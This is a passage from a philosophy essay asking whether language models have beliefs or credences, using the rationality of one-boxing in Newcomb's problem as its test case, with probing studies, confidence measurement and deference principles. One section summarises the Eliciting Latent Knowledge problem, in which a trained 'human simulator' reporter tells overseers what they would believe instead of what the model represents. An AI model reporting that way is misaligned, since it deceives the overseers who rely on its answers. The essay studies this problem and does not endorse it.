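In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider such instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent whose beliefs last only as long as the conversation. Or there might be one stable agent whose goal is to please the user, and who often says things it doesn't believe. Smolin and Wilder's results lend some support to the first reply. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several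 independent lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. If those answers express credences, some of the credences belong to a particular conversation as well as to the model's weights.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the objection that a model only produces text and so never acts. They reply that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which break a goal into parts, write and test programs over many steps, and change the plan when it fails. But a user sets those goals, current agents generally start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given them a mix of tendencies instead of one set of aims. Goldstein and Levinstein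 conclude that it remains open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, on which believing something is having roughly the right pattern of dispositions, whatever mechanism produces them. A believer tends to say certain things, act in certain ways, draw certain conclusions, and feel surprise if the belief turns out false. If a subject has only part of the pattern, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief. A post-trained model that defends one-boxing whenever someone asks, advises it, and designs software that does it would have much of the pattern for R, though perhaps none of the feelings. A model that defends one-boxing and then takes both boxes would be an in-between case. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) looks for mismatches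 of this general kind by comparing the feature of an option that a model names as having mattered most with how the model chooses.

### What the state does inside the model

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects. For example, a credence in rain rises when clouds gather, combines with other beliefs (such as "rain will delay the match"), and leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who speak of a model's "confidence" usually mean this kind of state, one that helps cause the model's behaviour and doesn't just summarise its choices. On the functionalist view, the material doesn't matter, so a computer could have such a state just as a brain can.

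A state with this role for R would have to change in response to reasons for and against one-boxing, affect the model's views on related questions such as the smoking lesion, and help determine which boxes the model takes or recommends. The probability of an author type has a different role: it changes in response to headings and turns of phrase, and helps determine what the model predicts for the rest of the page.

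Research on the inner workings of models has found states with fairly rich roles. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained *probes*, separate programs meant to infer facts from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that position. Learning to predict moves had given the network a representation of the board, which it used to make its predictions.

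Other experiments come closer to the case of hidden authors. In a *hidden Markov model*, a process moves among states that an observer can't see, and the current state determines how probable each symbol is to be produced. An observer who knows the process can use the symbols so far to calculate the probability of each hidden state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 study in which networks trained on such sequences learned to represent these probabilities internally. They call these representations, in effect, a set of credences about the hidden state.

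*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to language models given such a process in a prompt. Two sets of probabilities for the hidden states can imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. In the same way, a population of waverers and a population of two camps both implied a probability of 0.39 for the first answer on a page, but different probabilities for a pair of answers. The researchers altered only the part of a model's internal state that did not affect its prediction of the next symbol. In every model family except Gemma, later layers tended to preserve this change better than a random change of the same size.

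This makes it quite plausible that a base model has something like a credence about who is writing, since the author's type is much the same kind of hidden state. It gives no similar reason to think the model has a credence in R, because whether one-boxing is rational affects the text only through what authors think about it.

### Whether a predictor's states aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues offer an argument that would rule out beliefs of any kind in a base model, including beliefs about authors. They grant that its internal states may represent the world, and ask whether any of those representations is a belief. Their argument has four steps:

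1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A person who falsely believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. There is nothing wrong with merely imagining it.
2. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are correct if they help it give the right probabilities to the next token.
3. This is so even if the model builds up a picture of the world. If a false but simpler picture helped it learn the text better, the falsehood would not be a defect.
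4. So none of the model's states has truth as its standard, and none is a belief.

R illustrates the third step. Suppose two-boxers are right, and a base model has a state that treats one-boxing as rational, which helps it continue pages from a one-boxers' forum. Nothing is wrong with that state by the standard of prediction.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object to this kind of reasoning in general. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they accept that truth is not the goal of predictive training, but say that a model might still track the truth as a means to predicting well. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and we still track the truth in some areas some of the time.

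Hofweber and colleagues accept that true representations help with prediction, but they argue that a false one would be no worse merely for being false. The comparison with evolution counts against this point too, because the same reasoning would make human beliefs correct whenever they help us reproduce. Most people would say instead that a state can have its own function within a larger process. The heart's function is to pump blood, although it evolved because animals with good hearts had more young. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss theories of representation built on this idea. Small, dark, moving objects reliably trigger a certain state in toads, and toads with that state caught more flies, so the state's function is to detect such objects. Training similarly favours weights that reduce error. If a network predicts geography texts better because one of its states tracks where cities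 are, then tracking their locations is plausibly that state's function, and a mistake about those locations is a failure by the state's own standard.

The objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that no state of a base model could be a belief, but it gives much less reason to think that R in particular is one. Nearly everyone who writes about the capital of France names the right city, so tracking the truth about capitals greatly improves a model's predictions. Writers on Newcomb's problem disagree, so if a model already had information about who was writing, adding information about who was right would not improve its predictions of their next words. There may be an exception if careful reasoning about the boxes tends to lead people to the truth, because a model that followed the reasoning itself might better predict a careful author's conclusion. But the model would then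 be helped by information about which arguments persuade careful people, whether or not those arguments are sound.

Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can give a model's states the missing aim. When human raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true. Connecting a model to a camera might do the same, as long as the images influence its internal states as perception influences ours. Training on text might also work if the developers chose the text *because* it was true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, since the argument concerns what the states are for.

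But raters reward answers they believe, so the link to truth may be too indirect. Hofweber and colleagues note that philosophers have a similar worry about human perception, because it arguably presents only how things appear.

Raters can't look up R as they could a capital city, so their rewards don't make a model's state about R more likely to be true, whichever answer they favour. If enough raters prefer a balanced survey of both positions, training might leave the model with no settled answer.

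This still doesn't show that a post-trained model can't have a belief about R. A philosopher's view about the boxes is a belief because it comes from the same faculty as her beliefs about trains and capitals, even though nobody has ever corrected it by checking the answer. If training on questions that raters can check gives a model a general capacity to work out what is true, then a state the same capacity produces about R could inherit the aim. Whether a model represents R the way it represents ordinary facts is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to develop ways to investigate it.

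### Three ways of measuring confidence

Keeling and Street divide the usual methods for measuring a model's credences into three groups. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probability it gives to a word such as "yes" or "true". Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that even if models have credences, these methods may not detect them.

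When a model reports "70%", that number comes from a random draw that might have produced "60%" or "80%" instead. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence. But people's reports also vary, and Keeling and Street accept that a cluster of reports around 70% might be informative.

Another problem with collecting many answers is that their spread depends on settings the user chooses. One setting, *temperature*, controls how strongly the sampling program favours likely tokens. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" rises to about 0.69, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.55. Nothing inside the model has changed, so these can't all be its credence. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes the answers look more consistent.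 Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding nothing. But they say that even then we lack an explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief. With R, the frequency might reflect how often different kinds of author would give that answer.

Using output probabilities avoids the need for sampling. Keeling and Street consider several rules for turning them into credences, including a version of the assent ratio. They object that this ratio leaves out words such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. "Unsure" is a common and sensible answer to R. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "probably" a probability of 0.12, the numbers and the meanings of the words are two separate scales of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine them. The probabilities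 also change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

Smolin and Wilder's later results weaken this scepticism somewhat, at least for capable models and questions of fact. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted a model's other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. So the reports contain information about something that also influences the model's decisions. Keeling and Street could reply that this something might not be a credence, and Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

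### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. The usual way to get honest credences out of people is to pay them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money, and money may not motivate it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and say that each is a matter of degree.

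**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs can help explain why a model does so well only if it has many of them. The test needs questions with known answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly exclude forecasts, unsettled science and most of philosophy. R has no agreed answer, so no one can score a model's state about it for accuracy.

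The accuracy requirement is also too easy to meet by accident. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, including negations in the test lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Keeling and Street add that even a probe that works might not have found a belief. If a model's desires happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could predict the truth from the desires.

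**Coherence** requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. A method that works for two sentences must also work for the claim that both are true. One can test for coherence without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences of 0.9 both that it is even and that it is odd would clearly be a mistake.

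The same goes for R. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in R and 0.6 in not-R. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to add up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. The total here is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not one-boxing is rational. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would total 0.50 in either case. A subject who wants to be accurate therefore has a reason to avoid the first pair, even if she will never learn the answer. Hofweber and colleagues use this form of argument, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce, to show that a model trained for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences. They don't expect the same of a base model, because the text it learns from contradicts itself.

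Hofweber and colleagues report this influence of the text in related work, where they trained a language model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. But current methods of updating a model's beliefs fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do. Coherence is also a weak test by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true". Estimates that 40% of authors accept R and 60% reject it also add up to 100%, as coherent credences in R and its negation would.

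**Uniformity** requires the model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that a method that works for cities also works for plants. This standard could help the most with contested questions, because a researcher could train a probe on settled facts and then apply it to R, where there is no answer to train on. If the model represents R the same way as those facts, that would also suggest that its state about R comes from the same general capacity.

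But the probe may have learned to detect what people accept instead of what is true, since the two mostly coincide on settled questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between factual truth and widely held belief. The overlap doesn't matter much for the capital of France, but with R, a reading of 0.4 might be a credence of 0.4 or might reflect how many people disagree. A researcher could try to separate truth from popular belief by training the probe on truths that most people get wrong. It would still be difficult to rule out every substitute for truth, since experts generally accept those truths and the probe could be detecting expert opinion.

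**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering a model's internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If its answer changes from an umbrella to a newspaper, the model was using the representation as one uses a belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. They found strong accuracy in large models, and altering the models' activity along the directions their probes identified reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for individual attention heads, the small components that move information between tokens. Mendozza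 and Søgaard take the results to support the view that models can have beliefs, on some standard philosophical accounts. These probes did considerably better than the ones that failed with negations. Moderate coherence is a greater concern for R than for ordinary facts, though, because coherence is one of the few things a researcher can check directly when the answer is unknown.

The standard of use also applies to R and suggests a way to tell a credence from a forecast. Suppose a researcher finds a candidate state in a post-trained model and alters it to favour one-boxing. If the state is a credence in R, the model should become more inclined to recommend one box when someone asks what is rational. Its predictions of what a committed two-boxer would write, or of the next survey's results, should stay about the same. If those predictions also change, the state probably concerns people's opinions.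 The experiment is much harder to run on a base model, which has no separate way of giving a verdict.

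## From the spread of opinion to an opinion of one's own

The historian of decision theory could form a credence in R without weighing the arguments herself. She knows how opinion divides, so she could trust the philosophers who have thought hard about the boxes and base her credence on their views. People form many of their beliefs this way. A *deference principle* is a rule for setting one's credence in a proposition based on what certain other people believe about it. If such a rule gave a credence in R based on the spread of opinion, a model with accurate information about that spread might have most of what it needed to form a credence of its own.

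### Treating someone as an expert

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, then so is Elga's, and he would follow her in the same way if she gave some other number. In general, a person with probabilities P treats an advisor as an expert if, for every proposition H in the advisor's field and every set of probabilities P′ that the advisor might have,

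P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H).

The idea comes from the logician Haim Gaifman. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, quotes Gaifman's 1988 definition of an expert as someone whose probability an agent adopts merely on learning what it is. Roussos notes that this definition doesn't help anyone identify experts. It describes the attitude of the person who defers, and that person could defer to someone with poor judgment.

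Elga defers to the forecaster because she has more information than he does and is good at judging what the information supports. But a drunk forecaster may draw silly conclusions from excellent data, and even a sober one may not know something Elga knows, for instance that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. In that case he should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding.

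Anyone who defers about R has to defer almost entirely to other people's judgement, because the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are in the statement of the problem and the main arguments are in print. A decision theorist may know some arguments that the historian's neighbour has never heard, but the historian has read them all. If she defers, it must be because she thinks others are better at telling which arguments are good.

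A credence that someone acquires by deference is still her own. Someone who believes a forecaster's prediction of rain packs an umbrella and is surprised if the day stays dry. If the historian deferred to the two-boxers, she would have a low credence in R, though the only reason she could give for it would be their opinion.

However, a divided profession has no single probability to defer to. *Deference Done Right* lists the kinds of expert to which one might defer, including highly rational agents, objective chances and one's own future credences, but the list does not include the share of a population that holds a view. Nor can one defer to each member separately. Roussos points out that nobody can fully defer to two experts who disagree, and that anyone who defers to them in turn ends up with the opinion of whoever spoke last.

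Meacham, in *Deference and Uniqueness*, discusses a principle that would make this conflict much worse. Greco and Hedden hold that if you think someone's belief is rationally permissible, and you have no relevant evidence they lack, you ought to share it. Anyone who thought that a well-read one-boxer and a well-read two-boxer were both being reasonable would then have to believe both R and its negation. Greco and Hedden conclude that a body of evidence never permits more than one opinion. Meacham instead rejects the principle. If someone must bet on a fair coin at even odds, it is permissible to pick either heads or tails, but she isn't obliged to pick both. Similarly, thinking an opinion permissible doesn't oblige one to share it, so the historian can consider both camps reasonable without agreeing with either.

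### When a credence equals a share

An obvious way to combine conflicting opinions is to average them. In *linear pooling*, one gives each person a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of their credences:

credence in R = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

Suppose that 40 of a hundred philosophers are one-boxers with a credence of 1 in R, the other 60 are two-boxers with a credence of 0, and all the weights are equal. The average is 0.40, which matches the share of one-boxers because everyone is certain. If the one-boxers had a credence of only 0.7 and the two-boxers had a credence of 0.05, the average would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31. Unequal weights would also change the average, as would any weight on the historian's own initial opinion.

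Averaging is also a doubtful way to learn from people who know different things. Suppose one forecaster has learned for certain that tomorrow will be dry, while another, who hasn't heard, gives rain a probability of 0.6. The right credence in rain is 0, and any average that gives the second forecaster some weight is too high. In other cases, averages are too cautious. If two forecasters start from even odds and each reach 0.7 on independent evidence, together they support a credence of about 0.84, but the average of their forecasts is still 0.7.

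Averaging is sometimes correct. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* notes that a Bayesian model can be set up to give the same answer as linear pooling. In one such model, exactly one of a hundred philosophers knows the answer, nobody can tell which one, and the other 99 decide by tossing coins. Each is equally likely to be the one who knows, and 40 are one-boxers, so the credence in R should be 0.40. Anyone who moves directly from "40% of philosophers accept R" to a credence of 0.4 is reasoning as if something like this were true.

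*Deference done better* (2021) suggests a practical test of deference. On its account, deferring to someone involves preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. The hedger in the betting example has a credence of 0.4 in R and switches to both boxes when the clear box holds more than $392,000. Someone who treats the population share as an expert's credence should be glad to let this hedger choose for her, whatever amount is in the clear box. The survey result alone gives her no obvious reason to do that.

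### A hundred judges

A better method is to treat each person's opinion as evidence and ask how strong it is. Suppose a hundred judges consider the boxes independently, and 60 favour two-boxing and 40 one-boxing. Before hearing from them, the historian gives each side a probability of 0.5. She also thinks each judge has the same probability *p* of being right, whichever side is right.

By Bayes's rule, every vote for two boxes multiplies the odds on two-boxing by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and every vote for one box divides them by the same amount. Forty votes on each side cancel out, so the final odds are

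(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²⁰.

At *p* = 0.55 this is about 55 to 1. The table gives the resulting credences for several values of *p*.

| Probability that each judge is right | Credence that two-boxing is rational | Credence in R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.505 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The split is the same in every row, but the resulting credence ranges from near certainty in two-boxing to near certainty in R. It matches the population share only if the judges are right about 50.5% of the time, and the only reason to choose that figure is to get the match. For a given *p*, the credence depends on the margin in votes rather than the share. At *p* = 0.55, a split of 510 to 490 among a thousand judges supports two-boxing just as strongly as 60 to 40 among a hundred, because the margin is 20 in both cases.

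It's easy to tell a story that supports a value below 0.5, though such a value may seem perverse. In ordinary life, it is almost always sensible to take a thousand dollars that's on offer. A one-boxer could say that this habit misleads people in the rare case where their choice is strong evidence about what is in the other box. A two-boxer could similarly say that the prospect of a million dollars misleads people.

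The historian might therefore be unsure of *p* itself. Suppose she is 75% confident that it is 0.55 and 25% confident that it is 0.45. Her credence in two-boxing should then be about 0.74. That is almost the same as her confidence that the majority of judges can be trusted, so the vote itself adds very little.

In the article on their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers decline to make this judgement of reliability. They say that surveys of philosophers are useful to future historians and to anyone who wants to make claims about what philosophers think. They add that the results might also give some guidance about which views are true if philosophy tends to converge to the truth. But it isn't clear to them that it does, so they don't claim this use.

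### Judges who are not independent, or not well chosen

In the 2020 survey, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by 84. If each respondent were independently right with probability 0.55, the odds that two-boxing is right would be about 21 million to 1. Nobody should be that confident. A large part of the problem is that the simple calculation assumes independence, but philosophers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers.

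Suppose the hundred judges consist of ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group copies its leader. The 60 to 40 split then amounts to six leaders against four, a margin of two. At *p* = 0.55, the credence in two-boxing falls from 0.98 to about 0.60. (This matches the 60% share of judges only by coincidence. If the leaders were right with probability 0.7, the credence would be about 0.84.) Real dependence is harder to measure, because a student who adopts her teacher's view after carefully checking the argument has done some independent work.

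A second assumption was that judges are as likely to be right if one-boxing is rational as if two-boxing is. McCoy and Prelec warn against this. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be correct if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right. McCoy and Prelec drop that condition because many people may share shallow, misleading information while only a few have better information. They suggest asking how people *would have* voted if the other answer were true. For example, 80% of philosophers might favour two boxes if two-boxing were rational, and 55% might favour them even if it weren't. A 60% vote for two boxes would then be evidence for R, because it is much closer to 55% than to 80%.

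No one can observe the other case, so McCoy and Prelec estimate it from people's predictions of each other's answers. For a question with two options, a simple version of their method picks the option that is more popular than people predicted. In the Metasurvey, the mean prediction for two boxes was 0.4 percentage points too high, so one-boxing was "surprisingly popular", but by far too small a margin to mean anything.

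The spread of opinion also depends on whom we count, since specialists in decision theory favour two boxes much more heavily than other philosophers do. There is less reason to defer to them than to cardiologists, whose judgment can be checked against what happens to their patients, because decision theorists have no such record on Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer can say that the specialists have been trained in a mistaken theory, and their agreement doesn't refute her.

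Elga's account of disagreement suggests why there may be no neutral way to choose. He argues that when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before considering the question, given what you know about the circumstances. This is straightforward if you and a friend get different answers to a long multiplication, because you can judge her arithmetic from her track record, without any view about this answer. If she was as likely as you to be right, your credence in your own answer should fall to 0.5 at most. If 99 people as good as her independently reached another answer, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

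Contested questions usually come in clusters, though. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set aside her views on the whole cluster, she would have too little left to form a definite opinion of Beth's reliability. R also belongs to a cluster, which includes the smoking lesion, whether a rational person can regret being rational, and whether a good theory should advise people to bind themselves against following it later. A one-boxer will tend to think two-boxers get several of these wrong.

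The historian can't rate the two camps by their success on neighbouring questions unless she has some opinion about those questions, and the same presumably applies to a base model. A predictor that estimates the split has one ingredient of a credence in R. It would also need an estimate of how reliable the judges are, which the split doesn't supply, and some process that combines the two into a state about R. Roussos argues that an agent can defer on a proposition she had never considered before, so the lack of an earlier credence in R is no obstacle. A more serious obstacle is the lack of anything that does the deferring. Training rewards a base model for predicting authors who defer to specialists, and the model can do this well without deferring to anybody.

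### What the truth contributes to prediction

A model can estimate how often people are right about R only if it represents R as something they can be right about. It might do so if the truth about R helped it predict text, as the truth about ordinary facts often does. Suppose a network trains on letters from a small town. On a wet day, several letters mention umbrellas, muddy shoes and a cancelled match. A network that infers rain from the first letter will predict the others better. Each writer's belief directly causes what she writes, but the network has no access to those beliefs, and the rain is a common cause of all of them. So there is good reason to expect the network to develop a state that tracks rain, much as Othello-GPT developed one that tracks the board.

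Unlike rain, R doesn't vary. Training can teach a network what difference rain makes because some days are dry. But the correct answer to whether one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem was the same when every page on the subject was written, so no page shows what people would have written if the answer were different. Any influence R has on authors is therefore already included in the frequencies that the network learns, and the network can get these right without representing R.

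It is also unclear whether R has any influence on authors. Gilbert Harman raised a similar doubt about morality in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He compares a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," with a person who turns a corner, sees some youths set fire to a cat, and at once judges that this is wrong. We would normally mention the proton to explain the physicist's thought, since it caused the trail. The moral judgement can be explained by the burning cat and the observer's upbringing and moral outlook. Harman argues that it adds nothing to say that the act really *was* wrong, because the observer would have made the same judgement anyway.

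The challenge applies to rationality with little change. Suppose a philosopher read Nozick as a student, was struck by how many one-boxers end up rich, found the two-boxers' reply unconvincing, and so wrote that one should take only the opaque box. This history seems to explain her sentence completely, and a two-boxer could accept all of it. If so, a network that represented her reading and temperament would gain nothing by also representing R.

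Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in the 1980s that moral facts often belong in good explanations, as when we might say that a dictator ordered a massacre because he was depraved. Sturgeon also proposed asking what the observer would have thought if the act had *not* been wrong. For setting fire to a cat to be all right, something else about the scene would have to be different, perhaps that the "cat" was a toy. The observer would then probably not have condemned the act, so her judgement depends on whether it is wrong.

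A similar test for R can't establish which standard of rationality is correct, because each side's advice closely follows its own standard. One-boxing can only stop being rational if something in the problem changes. By a one-boxer's standard, lowering the predictor's accuracy to 50% would be enough, and one-boxers would then recommend taking both boxes. Two-boxers would recommend taking one box if doing so could somehow cause the million to appear. To predict an author's judgement, it's enough to know both standards and which one the author uses.

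### Whether sound arguments persuade because they are sound

A more promising reply appeals to reasoning. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many primes because they have followed a proof. They find the proof convincing largely because each step is valid, so its soundness helps explain their belief. If philosophers also respond to good arguments, then whichever argument about the boxes is sound should have persuaded some of them for that reason, and the truth about R would have influenced the text.

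This could well be true, but the evidence for it is weak. The division of opinion barely changed between 2009 and 2020, though one might have expected the sounder argument to win more support over that time. Defenders of two-boxing can cite the specialists, who have examined the arguments most closely, but selection or training might explain the specialists' views equally well.

Even if soundness does persuade, a predictor gains from representing it separately from persuasiveness only where the text includes unsound arguments that persuade people or sound ones that don't. This happens in mathematics when an attractive proof appears, someone finds a gap, and later papers stop relying on it. Something similar happened with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to show that it isn't there.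 Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant explained this in 1990, thousands of readers wrote to tell her that she was wrong. Anyone can check the answer by playing the game with cards, and many doubters changed their minds. A model that could work out the right answer would be better at predicting who later admitted a mistake.

Newcomb's problem has produced no corrections of this kind, and playing the game wouldn't produce one. A model might still learn from mathematics and puzzles how to assess arguments, apply that ability to Newcomb's problem, and form a view of R as a by-product. This is probably the best reason to expect a predictor to have any state about R. But both standard arguments are valid. Each conclusion follows from its own premise about which probability belongs in the sum, so an ability to find gaps in proofs wouldn't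 favour either. The model would have to judge the premises, and mathematics doesn't settle those.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

Even when a model represents the truth, its answers may report something else. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, described this problem in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report uses the example of a vault that contains a diamond, and a network that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. To predict well, the network probably has to represent where the diamond is. Its developers then train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it when its answers match their own.

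Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the network's internal state and reports it. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera footage would believe and reports that instead. The two give identical answers as long as the developers judge correctly. But if a thief removes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

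The same contrast applies to a model trained to answer questions about Newcomb's problem, but R is a harder case. With the vault, developers could stage a theft to find out which reporter they had, but they can't stage a case in which they know the truth about R and the people rating the answers are wrong. The human simulator's task is also poorly defined for R, because well-informed people disagree about it. The simulator would have to imitate a one-boxer, imitate a two-boxer, or say that opinion is divided.

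The report also assumes that the network has the knowledge and that the task is to extract it. This is reasonable for the diamond, because the diamond affects what the cameras show. For R, a direct translator may have nothing to translate, because training puts at most weak pressure on a base model to settle which side is right.

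## Whether simulating a believer is a way of believing

A base model has to work out what each side would conclude, even if it never settles which side is right. Suppose a paper changes the numbers in Newcomb's problem. The clear box now holds $5,000, the opaque box holds $2,000,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The text breaks off at "so the better choice is worth more, by exactly". If these figures are new, the model can't copy the answer from another page. If the paper argues for two-boxing, it should continue with "$5,000", because taking both boxes adds that amount whatever is in the opaque one. If it argues for one-boxing, it should continue with "$1,195,000", because one box is worth 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $1,600,000 and two are worth 0.2 × $2,000,000 + $5,000 = $405,000.

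A network that reliably completes both versions has carried out both calculations, or something equivalent. But a network that has reasoned like a two-boxer doesn't necessarily hold the two-boxer's conclusion. People often acquire beliefs by reasoning, but they also reason from assumptions they don't accept. To prove that √2 is irrational, a mathematician supposes that it equals a fraction in lowest terms and deduces that the top and bottom are both even, without ever believing that such a fraction exists. Whether a conclusion becomes a belief depends on what the reasoner does with it next.

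### Pretend premises and where their conclusions go

Philosophers and psychologists have studied this question in their work on how people predict one another. According to one account, the "theory theory", we apply general knowledge about minds, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a rival account, *simulation theory*, in which we use our own minds as models of other people's. To predict a chess opponent's move, a player imagines having his position and aims, uses her own decision-making to choose a move under that pretense, and predicts that he will make it. Goldman accepted that people also use general knowledge.

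A simulation can go wrong if the predictor's own opinions influence it. People who know the answer to a question tend to overestimate how many others know it, and Goldman explains such errors as failures to keep one's own beliefs out of the simulation. A committed one-boxer might write a two-boxer's paragraph badly for the same reason.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's 2000 account of pretence also explains why conclusions drawn in pretence don't become beliefs. In an experiment they discuss, by the psychologist Alan Leslie, a child pretends to fill two cups with tea. The experimenter turns one cup upside down, shakes it, and asks which cup is empty. Two-year-olds point to that cup, although both were empty all along. Nichols and Stich suggest that the mind has a separate workspace for pretend premises. The child reasons about these premises in her ordinary way, and her ordinary beliefs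 fill in what the premises leave open, such as that tea falls out of an upturned cup. But she doesn't come to believe that there is tea on the table, so she doesn't try to wipe it up.

A conclusion is *kept apart* if a subject uses it to work out or act out what someone would say or do, but not as a premise in her own reasoning or a guide to her own choices. The historian of decision theory keeps "one should take both boxes" apart when she writes a two-boxer's next paragraph. She does form a new belief about the author, namely that a two-boxer faced with these payoffs would recommend taking both boxes.

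People who simulate a belief can come to hold it. In the 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King found that students who had to improvise a talk in favour of an assigned opinion tended to move toward it more than students who only listened. If the historian came to accept two-boxing after years of writing as a two-boxer, her belief about R would have begun as a simulation. It would be a belief because she had started to rely on the conclusion herself, which simulating a two-boxer didn't require.

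### Pretence with nothing outside it

The historian's pretence is easy to describe because much of her life lies outside it. She has a job and opinions about other philosophers, and she would have to decide for herself if somebody offered her the boxes. A base model has no obvious counterpart to any of this. It only continues texts, so all its conclusions about the boxes belong to one author or another.

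*Pretence* may be the wrong word for simulating a believer. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) discusses an argument by Summerfield and colleagues that a model that can only role-play can't be pretending, because there is no underlying agent to do the pretending. Berger and Dung also warn that "role-play" is a technical term in debates about AI and has little in common with the pretend play that psychologists study.

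If a model has no opinions outside its simulations of authors, it seems more accurate to say that it reasons temporarily from their premises than that it believes their conclusions. One might count those conclusions as its beliefs because it has no other opinions for them to differ from, but that isn't enough. A belief also serves as a premise wherever it is relevant. The model uses the two-boxer's conclusion as a premise only until the page ends, and on the next page it may use the one-boxer's instead.

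The model may have more beliefs of its own than this suggests. The simulated one-boxer and the simulated two-boxer both multiply correctly, prefer a million dollars to a thousand, and would say that Paris is in France. Nichols and Stich's child fills in her tea party from her own beliefs except where the game overrides them, and a network may similarly use a shared stock of information to fill in every author. If a base model has beliefs about the world, this shared information is the place to look for them. But an answer to R can't be part of it in the way that arithmetic is, because the two authors answer R differently. The model could still have a default answer for authors who show no sign of their type, but as the forum example showed, that default may only reflect which type is more common.

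### Who would hold the belief

Someone who thinks a simulated two-boxer's conclusion is a belief has to say whose belief it is. A useful test case is a model that defends one-boxing in one conversation and two-boxing in another, or switches sides halfway through a conversation.

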